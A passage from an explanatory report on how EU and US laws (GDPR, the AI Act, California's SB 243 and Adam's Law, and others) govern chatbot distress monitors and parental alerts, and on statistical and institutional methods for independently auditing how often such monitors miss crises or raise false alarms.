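The GDPR applies to all personal data, including typed text. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

Data about mental health get extra protection, so an operator needs a special justification to process them, usually the person's explicit consent. A distress score very likely counts as mental health data even when it is wrong, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the extra protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. An exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it fits an unconscious patient much better than a routine scan of every user's messages.

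Under the GDPR, if an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must approve it when the child is under an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. The preamble adds that parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A youth helpline can therefore talk to a 12-year-old who doesn't want her parents to know, but a homework chatbot that also looks for distress has a much weaker case for going without parental consent.

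The GDPR also gives Lena the right to get a copy of her data and have errors corrected, a remedy missing from her story. The operator should have told her at the start why it collects the data and who may receive them. National data protection authorities enforce these rights, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It is less clear whether a score of 0.72 is an "error". The operator could reply that the software did produce that score, and Lena might then have to settle for a note that the lines were fiction.

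The GDPR and the AI Act do little to regulate private individuals who use AI to monitor someone else. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act's duties for users of AI don't apply to personal, non-professional use. A regulator can pursue the company that makes a monitoring app, but a husband who reads his wife's mood reports falls mainly under criminal law.

The 2026 amendments do help with errors that fall more heavily on some groups. To find out whether a monitor misreads Black users more often, an operator needs to know which users are Black, and the GDPR restricts that information too. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers of AI systems in general, no longer just providers of high-risk ones, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require every operator to run this check.

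### California's first chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines these as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general chatbot that helps with both spreadsheets and loneliness is probably covered.

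An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must describe the protocols, give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, and leave out anything that identifies users. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't specify which methods qualify.

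The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a monitor works because it can rise while each user's chance of getting a referral falls, as in the dispute over ChatGPT's hotline messages. The law doesn't require anyone to report how many crises were missed or how many referrals were unnecessary.

### What Adam's Law requires for children

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, and most of it applies only to operators that admit users under 18. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. For apps, operators will mostly get the age from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store. Where that signal isn't enough, draft rules would not let operators rely solely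 on a user's own statement of her age.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise how the operator tested for four kinds of harm to children:

- physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

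The operator must also name the research and public benchmarks it used, and explain why if it relied on public benchmarks alone. It must then take reasonable steps against the risks it found. Since privacy is on the list, one could reasonably expect an operator to examine its false alerts as well as its missed crises, but neither appears in the law.

The crisis rules go further than SB 243. An operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent, connect the child directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. Alerting parents is therefore optional. An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child it is doing so, and must have warned the child beforehand that it might. OpenAI and Meta have not yet made clear whether they tell teenagers about each alert, so the rules will settle the question in California.

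The law also makes an exception for dangerous homes. The parent gets the notice only if it "does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child". That would protect the test character Amara, whose father had threatened her life, but only if the operator knew about him, and nothing requires it to ask. Under a separate clause, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot must notify a parent "if practicable". This clause has no exception for dangerous homes.

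By default, push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are off, and use is limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a linked parent can change these settings. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16. The memory rule is more flexible for users aged 16 and 17, and it exempts information needed for any child's safety. OpenAI's safety summaries could probably continue under that exemption, so a mistaken note about Lena's monologue might remain even with memory turned off.

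Operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, expressing romantic interest, or discouraging a child from taking a worry to a suitable adult. These rules cover much of the emotional pressure that Europe's manipulation ban might miss, because they apply without proof of significant harm.

The law also bars operators from selling children's chatbot data or using it for anything beyond providing the service, protecting safety and security, and meeting legal obligations. An arrangement like the one between Crisis Text Line and Loris would break these rules if a companion chatbot's operator tried it with children's chats. "Safety" is a broad purpose, though. The law also doesn't define "sell", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover chat logs transferred in a bankruptcy.

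### Who audits the chatbots, and who sees the results

Adam's Law requires an independent child safety audit of each chatbot by January 2029, or before its first release if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators also need an audit before a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows that it increases the danger to children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year are exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta will have to pay for audits, but many smaller companion app companies won't, even though their chatbots can be just as risky.

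SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depended on a companion bill, AB 1405. Newsom signed that bill too, so the second version should apply. That version omits the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, though SB 1119's official summary still mentions the requirement.

AB 1405 instead regulates the auditors. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency may conduct these audits from January 2029. They can't have a financial interest in the operator, audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job there in the past 12 months. An individual auditor also can't negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned taking one for a year afterwards. Registration requires a fee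 and disclosures but no exam, and the state must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. The agency doesn't have to open the register until the day the first audits are due.

The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary documentation. It reports on whether the operator's policies, controls and practices meet the law. The report must cover the testing behind the operator's safety measures, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat those tests or measure how often the monitor is wrong.

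The full report goes to the operator, which has 30 business days to send a summary to California's attorney general and 90 days to publish a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", with trade secrets and private details redacted. The attorney general must keep that report confidential but can use it in enforcement. Earlier versions of the bill, collected by CalMatters (2026), would have sent every full report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them. Under the final law, outsiders mainly see what the operator chooses to summarise.

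Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on what chatbots may say, but not over a skipped audit or a sale of their data.

| Date | What starts in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect, including the duty to determine ages |
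| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis rules, parental controls and data limits; yearly reports under SB 243 |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaints system and for operators' first tests of whether families can find the controls |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits; only registered auditors may conduct them |
| 1 January 2032 | The exemption from audits for smaller operators ends |

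Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, such as the reminder every three hours to take a break. It does not postpone the deletion, but the replacements do not begin until July 2027. California children may therefore have fewer guaranteed protections in the first half of 2027 than they did in 2026, though the duty to refer users in crisis continues throughout.

### Reading workers' moods in California

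Newsom also signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous system. It sets no effective date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) gives as the default for bills signed that month.

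AB 1883 applies whether or not a tool uses biometric data, unlike the EU AI Act's ban. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes software that collects employees' communications, so an employer that scans emails for signs of despair could break California law without falling under the EU ban. AB 1883 makes no exception for employees who consent.

Its safety clause is hard to interpret. It says the ban doesn't stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tool doesn't do what the ban describes. This could mean that any tool that ensures safety is lawful, even one that infers emotions, or that a safety tool is lawful only if it doesn't infer them. A California Assembly committee's analysis shows that an earlier version clearly took the second approach, and *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the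 later bill the same way. But an employer's whole defence of a distress monitor would be that it ensures safety, and under the final wording the employer could argue that this is enough.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Lawmakers removed employees' own right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. A lawyer quoted by Rosanes thinks employees may still be able to bring penalty claims on the state's behalf under another California law.

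### The rest of the United States

No federal law specifically covers distress monitors. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could bring a case against a company that promised parents an alert and didn't send one. It also enforces the federal rules on children's online data, but those require parental consent for children under 13, so they don't cover Lena, who is 15.

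In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to young people. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement and what they do with users' conversations. The FTC can require such answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and can use what it learns to decide whether to bring a case.

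School monitoring software comes under older laws. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that receive certain federal discounts to have a policy of monitoring minors' online activity, but it states that it doesn't require them to track identifiable users. A school can comply without software that reads diaries. The federal law on education records lets parents inspect their child's records and ask for corrections. The Department of Education enforces that law, but families can't sue under it, and it doesn't require anyone to count false alerts.

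Several states have their own chatbot laws. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing users' suicidal thoughts, and the state's attorney general enforces this requirement. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, a broader category than California's definition covers.

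Definitions like these decide which products a law covers, so companies have good reason to try to influence them. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Google was involved in drafting state laws while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. If a state dropped the word "only" from an exemption like California's for productivity tools, it could release a general chatbot from the whole law. Legislators still need technical advice, and a company that runs chatbots can tell them which rules would be unworkable.

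In Congress, the CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, would require companies to tell a parent about a minor's conversations involving suicidal thoughts. California leaves such alerts optional. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep minors off AI companions altogether. That would make parental alerts largely unnecessary on the products it covers, except for teenagers who get access by lying about their age.

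### Where one law requires what another restricts

An operator has to work out which users are in crisis before it can refer them to help. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that SB 243 may lead operators to analyse users' conversations and keep sensitive mental health information, in tension with existing privacy duties. A company that serves both markets has to detect suicidal thoughts in California and justify processing health data in Europe. It could ask European users for explicit consent, but those who refuse may include people in danger.

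The two systems also differ on how long to keep the data. Under the GDPR, an operator should delete personal data it no longer needs. Under Adam's Law, once an operator has notified a parent under the crisis rules, it must keep conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm for at least three years. Lena's monologue arguably indicates no such risk, but an operator that had just warned her father of one might violate the law by deleting it. The rule preserves evidence for bereaved families, but it also means that some false alarms will stay on file until a teenager is an adult.

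Illinois goes furthest in the other direction, with a law passed in August 2025 that forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states in therapy. Services such as Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot, which alerts therapists to signs of danger, might have to be redesigned there. New York requires AI companions to look for suicidal thoughts, while Illinois restricts similar detection in therapy, where a trained person is available to respond.

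Even within Adam's Law, two duties are in tension. The operator must take measures to stop its chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The operator must also act when it determines that a threat of suicide is credible and imminent, which is close to a clinical judgment. A separate classifier with human reviewers would probably satisfy both rules. Having the chatbot itself ask a concerned question is often the best way to correct a false alarm, but it might worry the company's lawyers.

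### Which overseer covers which monitor

The table lists the bodies with the most direct authority over each kind of monitor. Many of these bodies can demand information or punish violations, but none of the laws above requires an operator to publish how many crises its monitor misses or how many of its alerts are false.

| Monitor | Main overseer in the EU | Main overseer in the US | Largest gap |
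|---|---|---|---|
| Steering inside a chatbot | AI Office or market surveillance authority for harmful manipulation; data protection authority | FTC; California prosecutors for children | Harmless but hidden steering is mostly legal |
| Alerts to a parent | Data protection authority | FTC; California prosecutors | Operators needn't ask whether home is safe |
| Alerts to an adult's chosen contact | Data protection authority | FTC | Adam's Law and its audits are about children |
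| School software that reads text | Data protection authority | School board; Department of Education | Nobody has to count errors or outcomes |
| App installed by a parent or partner | Data protection authority, for the vendor | FTC, for the vendor; criminal prosecutors | Regulators rarely reach the person who misuses it |
| Watch or voice software that reads mood | Market surveillance authority | FTC | EU high-risk rules start in December 2027 and spare older designs |
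| Monitor at work | Market surveillance authority for biometric data; data protection authority for text | California's Labor Commissioner | Text escapes the EU's ban, and California's safety clause is unclear |

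## How can outsiders audit a monitor that reads private conversations?

From 2029, California will require audits of many chatbots that children use, but the auditors won't have to measure how often a monitor is wrong. Anyone who wants to measure this can find false alerts by checking the operator's list of flagged conversations. To find missed crises, they also have to read unflagged conversations, which means reading what thousands of people wrote in confidence.

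Other methods avoid some of that reading, but each leaves something out.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Whose private chats the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether an alert arrives, and how fast | How often real users are missed | Nobody's |
| Samples of real conversations | Missed crises and false alerts | What happened afterwards | Those of thousands of people |
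| Inspection of rules and thresholds | What the operator wants the monitor to do | How well the monitor does it | Nobody's |
| Follow-up after alerts | Whether an alert helped or did harm | Crises that led to no alert | Few or nobody's |

### Posing as a user

Outsiders can use test accounts without the operator's help. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that testers imitate the way young people use a product, in single messages and longer exchanges, and add industry benchmarks. Test accounts work well for checking anything a user or parent can see, including chatbot replies that a count of alerts wouldn't reveal. OpenAI announced its eating disorder alerts on 18 August 2026, but the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that they didn't start until 10 September. Its testers also saw ChatGPT tell a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although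 the account was linked to a parent's and the alerts were on.

Testers can also compare products. The institute found that on mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures like those it tried on ChatGPT led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

When no alert arrives, the result is harder to interpret. The institute got none on more than a dozen new accounts. Suppose there were exactly 12, and let *p* be the chance that such a conversation triggers an alert. The highest *p* that would still produce no alerts in one test out of 20 comes from:

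$$(1-p)^{12} = 0.05$$

The upper limit on how often the alerts work is about 22%, so the test seems to rule out a system that catches most explicit disclosures. But OpenAI objects that many of the accounts had not finished linking. If only 3 of the 12 accounts had finished, the limit rises to 63%, and the alerts could work more than half the time. The real limits are higher, because the 12 accounts shared four characters and so weren't independent tests.

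Testers can look for false alerts too. In a July 2026 update to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish edition of its parental controls announcement, OpenAI writes that its alerts about accounts banned for violence aren't meant for fiction, gaming, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. If an auditor wrote 300 violent scenes for an imaginary drama class and no alert came, the false alert rate for scenes like those would probably be below 1%. That rate might not hold for real teenagers' fiction, which may be stranger than anything the auditor thought of.

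An audit's findings depend heavily on the scripted messages it uses. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated chatbots unacceptable for teenagers' emotional support, even though they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. An audit that used only explicit messages would have missed much of the problem.

Audit results also go out of date. The Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager in November 2025 and found weaknesses such as delayed enforcement. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that these findings don't show how the current product performs.

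An operator that recognises testers could treat them better than it treats customers, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. The operator could also ban testers, and one decent reason to do so is that a fake crisis takes up time reviewers may need for a real one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their products in good faith.

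### 164,000 users for 246 cases

Only real conversations can show how many real crises a monitor misses. Suppose the true miss rate is 20%, and an auditor wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of real cases the auditor needs is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

Here 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence, 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares missed and caught, and 0.05 is the margin of error.

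OpenAI estimates that real cases make up 0.15% of weekly users, so the auditor has to pick about 164,000 users at random (246 ÷ 0.0015) to expect 246 real cases. At five minutes per user, reading their conversations would take one person nearly eight years of full-time work. Halving the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5 would require four times as many users.

Smaller audits give less precise estimates. The test of SHIELD included 64 concerning conversations, and Ben-Zion and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 47.1% to 70.5% for its sensitivity. SHIELD might therefore miss anywhere from less than a third of such conversations to more than half.

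About 49 of the 246 people would be users in crisis whom the monitor had missed, which creates a problem that auditors of company accounts don't have. If the conversations are from last night, the auditor can hardly just record the error, but responding means identifying the user. Using conversations that are several months old makes this less urgent, but it means auditing an older version of the monitor. Either way, the auditor and the operator need to agree beforehand on who responds and how.

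### What a smarter sample can hide

An auditor can cut the reading by concentrating on users with high scores. Take the better of the two invented monitors, which watched a million users, caught 1,200 of 1,500 real cases and raised about 1,000 false alerts. Suppose the missed cases fall like this:

| Score | Users | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| Just below it | 10,000 | 250 |
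| Low | 987,800 | 50 |

An auditor who checks everyone in the first two groups reads the conversations of 12,200 users instead of 164,000. The auditor finds 250 misses among 1,450 cases and reports a miss rate of 17%, close to the true 20%.

But the sample relies on the monitor's own scores, so it is worst at finding the cases the monitor is least able to detect, such as people who hint, write in an unfamiliar dialect or use a private code. If the low group contained 600 real cases instead of 50, the auditor would read the same 12,200 users' conversations and report the same 17% miss rate, although the true rate would be 41%.

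The auditor must therefore read conversations from some randomly chosen users in the low group. Suppose the auditor picks 10,000 of these users and finds no real cases. As many as 300 real cases could still remain in the whole group, so the miss rate could be between 17% and about 31%. If the auditor finds one, it represents about 99 others, and the estimated miss rate rises from 17% to 23%. Wrongly labelling a single conversation as a real case would have the same effect, so several clinicians should check every case from this group.

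Auditors can also use a second, separately built monitor to estimate how many cases both monitors missed. Suppose clinicians confirm 1,200 cases found by the operator's monitor and 1,000 found by the other one, with 800 on both lists. The operator's monitor found 80% of the second list. If it is equally good at finding everyone else, there are 1,200 ÷ 0.8, or 1,500, cases. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the two monitors tend to miss the same cases, as language models trained on similar text may. If that raised the overlap to 950 cases, the estimate would fall to 1,263, and the operator's monitor would seem to miss only 5% of cases when it really missed 20%.

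### Who may read the logs

Auditors could read a sample of conversations on the operator's premises or in a secure online workspace, with names removed and no way to copy text. Even without names, a conversation about a breakup, a school and a father's job may identify someone. The workspace should log what each auditor opens so that someone can check on the auditors.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has a procedure that could serve as a model. Researchers can ask a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data to study risks to society, including harm to minors. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The DSA was written mainly with public posts and recommendation systems in mind,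 so the procedure would need stricter limits for private chats.

Asking users for permission is fairer, and the audit of Ash used conversations only from people who had agreed to share data for research. But the people who agree may not be representative of all users, and someone hiding their distress from everyone seems especially likely to refuse.

### Inspecting the rules

An auditor can read a monitor's instructions, thresholds and reviewer guidelines without seeing anybody's chats. The auditor may learn from them that the operator raised a threshold because its reviewers had fallen behind, which no user could notice. The auditor also needs a dated list of changes, since an operator can change the instructions the day after the inspection.

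Ben-Zion and colleagues published SHIELD's prompts and code but withheld the 100 test prompts to keep them out of future models' training data. Elsewhere, the paper calls the benchmark an open resource, which contradicts withholding the test prompts. Audits in general should let outsiders read the rules while keeping the test questions secret.

Auditors can't judge how well a monitor works from its rules alone, since the performance of even SHIELD's rules depended on the model that applied them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems they could find with access to a system's internals and documentation.

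For a distress monitor, the most useful inside access may simply be the ability to feed secret test conversations directly into the operator's classifier and see each score and the reviewer's decision. With this access, the institute could have learned in an afternoon whether ChatGPT's software had missed the institute's test conversations or a reviewer had dismissed them.

### Following people up

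None of these methods shows whether an alert helped. To find out, someone has to ask the monitored person and the alert's recipient, ideally a few months later and in separate interviews, because a parent may describe a calm conversation that the teenager remembers as an interrogation.

Many families won't answer an auditor who asks whether an alert helped. Suppose an auditor contacts 1,000 families and 300 reply, of whom 240 (80%) found the alert helpful. The true share of all families could be anywhere from 24%, if the alert helped none of those who didn't reply, to 94%, if it helped all of them. An independent clinic would probably get more replies than the operator, and more honest ones, but it needs the families' contact details. The operator could send the invitation on the clinic's behalf without learning who answered.

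Auditors could also start with people known to have been in crisis. A hospital could ask patients who have attempted suicide whether they used a particular chatbot, and whether an auditor may check if its monitor flagged them. With 246 patients who agreed and had shown signs of distress in their chats, the auditor could estimate the miss rate to within five percentage points without reading 164,000 users' conversations.

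The sample of patients would not be typical, because it would leave out people who died, people who never reached a hospital and people whose crisis an alert helped to prevent. Leaving out the last group would make the monitor look worse than it is. But every conversation would come from someone who had agreed to the audit.

### What an operator could publish

Outsiders would need fewer audits if operators published more. The institute wants OpenAI to state what triggers an alert and how quickly alerts should arrive, include the time of the conversation in each alert, and share data and its own test results with independent evaluators.

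| Published figure | What it would let outsiders check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in words and with examples | Whether an alert followed the operator's own rule | The wording can stay the same while the score needed for an alert changes |
| Flags, and the share that reviewers dismissed | Roughly how many false alarms the software raises | Reviewers also dismiss some real cases |
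| Alerts and police referrals, by reason | Whether the monitor is spreading to new purposes | The totals rise when the number of users does |
| Typical and longest delays | Whether the operator keeps its promise of an hour | Alerts that never went out have no delay |
| Estimated miss rate, with its margin and method | Whether the monitor finds people in danger | A poor sample can make it look low |

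The risk of evasion is a fair reason to keep exact scores and word lists private, but not error rates, because nobody can evade a monitor by knowing that it misses 20% of cases.

At least one company has published an unflattering number about its own product. When OpenAI released its estimates of suicidal conversations in October 2025, it admitted that its tools failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That figure covers ChatGPT's replies, not alerts.

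### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the same day as the institute's assessment. Reuters' account, in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), includes these figures:

- Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.
- Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break.
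- In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

That account gives no figures on alerts, such as how many parents received one, how many alerts were false, how long they took or how many crises the system missed. The institute wrote the same day that nobody had published feature-by-feature safety data that would let a parent or a school check OpenAI's launch claims. Reuters also doesn't report how many families had linked their accounts, which Common Sense Media had asked in August.

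The figures that OpenAI did release are hard to interpret. An average of 15 minutes is reassuring about the typical teenager, but there can still be a small group of heavy users. If 2% of a hypothetical five million teenagers were heavy users, that would be 100,000 people. The heaviest users may also be the ones who most need a monitor that works.

The result for break reminders lacks a needed comparison, because chats also end without reminders. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by randomly omitting them from some conversations. How often reminders appear also matters. The institute's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

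### A log and a way to appeal

A log could show Lena details of her own case that public totals leave out: when the monitor flagged a conversation, what kind of risk it inferred, whether a reviewer agreed, who was told and when the operator will delete the record. She should be able to hide or delete the log, as with a log of steering, if someone at home might demand to see it.

If a thousand users donated such logs, an auditor could also see how often reviewers overrule the software, or whether users who write in Spanish get more alerts, without reading any chats. People with grievances would be overrepresented among the donors, so the results would be more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are.

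An appeal needs to go to someone other than the reviewer who approved the alert, and it needs a deadline. If Lena wins, the operator should correct the record and tell her father that the alert was a mistake, since he acted on it.

The Digital Services Act lets users in the EU take disputes over removed posts and suspended accounts to a certified body outside the company. The body's decisions aren't binding, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. A similar body could hear appeals about distress alerts, and it would be useful to publish the share it upheld. Such a body couldn't help people whose crises the monitor had missed, because they would have no alert to appeal.

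### Monitors that leave little to oversee

Auditors don't have to check who has read a record if the monitor never creates one. For example, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers, and it limits what the system may do with the data.

The rule says these systems must not continuously record data, or keep any beyond what is necessary for their purpose "within the closed-loop system". The data must not be available to third parties "at any time", and the system must delete them immediately after processing. People often summarise this as a requirement to run as a closed loop, but the rule allows some recording, and the article doesn't define a closed loop. European data protection law doesn't normally treat the company in charge of the data as a third party. If the same reading applies here, the closed loop and the deletion requirement are the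 main protections keeping the data from the carmaker.

A classifier on the user's phone could check chatbot conversations for distress, display a helpline and then discard the score. Apple's photo warnings for children already work on the phone. An alert to a parent has to leave the phone, but it could carry only the fact that there is a concern, with nothing stored elsewhere. A reviewer at the company can't check a conversation that never leaves the phone, so this design suits helpline banners much better than alerts to parents.

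Auditors have no logs to sample, so they have to test more before release. EU rules require carmakers to test drowsiness warnings on human drivers and compare them with a standard sleepiness scale. For a distress monitor, volunteers could try the software on their own phones and report its mistakes to the auditor. Researchers could also record the phone's network traffic, as Maier and colleagues did with parental-control apps, to check that the monitor sends no data off the phone. If it does send some data to the operator, an auditor could plant a marked conversation and check whether the operator still has it after the deletion date.

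Phones could still report totals without revealing who was distressed. Each phone would toss a virtual coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether it displayed a distress banner that week. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" from Lena's phone then reveals very little about her, because a quarter of all phones report "yes" purely by chance. If a share *p* of phones displayed a banner, the overall share of "yes" reports is:

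$$0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

If 25.1% of phones report "yes", *p* is about 0.2%. The coin tosses add noise, though. With a million phones, the margin of error is 0.17 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate of *p*. With 100 million, it falls to about 0.02 points. A giant company could use this method, but the maker of a small companion app could learn almost nothing from it.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

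An auditor who depends on the operator for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

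The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the lottery or the central fund. Distress is also harder to measure than smoke, which gives a lenient auditor more room for judgment.

| Audit or study | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual DSA audit | The platform | The platform | The platform, which may remove confidential parts |
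| Audit under Adam's Law | The operator | The operator, from a state register | The operator, in summary |
| DSA access for researchers | The researchers' funders | Researchers apply, and a regulator approves | The researchers |
| Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment | Charities and industry | The institute chooses what to test | The institute |

To limit the conflict of interest, the DSA bars auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result, from auditing a platform they sold related services to in the previous 12 months, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still picks the firm and pays it. Paying auditors from a central fund, financed by a levy on operators, would end that financial tie at little extra cost.

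The institute also takes industry money, but it chooses what to test and publishes without the companies' approval. Letting an operator comment can still improve an audit, as long as the operator can't stop publication. For example, OpenAI's comments revealed the linking delay.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold algorithm makers accountable, and that much depends on how the institutions around the audits work. Even an honest audit changes little if nobody has the power to act on a bad result.

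### Experts, and the people they advise about

Companies often point to their advisers as a sign of outside scrutiny. In July 2026, OpenAI described the safeguards, policies and experts behind its approach to teenagers. The company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI began in October 2025 with eight members, mostly researchers and clinicians. OpenAI said at the time that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

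Such a council can prevent mistakes that an audit would only find later. Before an alert goes out, a psychologist may notice that its wording would frighten parents. But the company chooses the members, decides what they see and can ignore their advice. Munmun De Choudhury's praise for Trusted Contact may well be deserved, but outsiders can't tell what the council opposed or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. OpenAI could show them by publishing the council's advice along with its own replies.

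None of the council's eight original members was a teenager, which matters because some of its questions aren't technical. Clinicians can estimate how many crises a lower threshold would catch, but they have no special authority on how many false alerts a 15-year-old should put up with, and they can't easily predict when she would stop confiding in the chatbot.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), based partly on a survey of people in the auditing business, recommends involving the people a system is most likely to harm. There are precedents for including teenagers. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, set up a council of 13- to 16-year-olds in 2024 to discuss online safety and wellbeing. In Lawrence, student journalists raised the threat to their confidential reporting.

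A dozen teenagers can't represent millions, and those who volunteer are likely to be more confident than most. An operator should therefore recruit some who have been the subject of an alert, including some whose alert was false, and let them meet without their parents. It should also pay them and give them a real decision, such as how an alert is worded or how long a teenager has to respond before it is sent.
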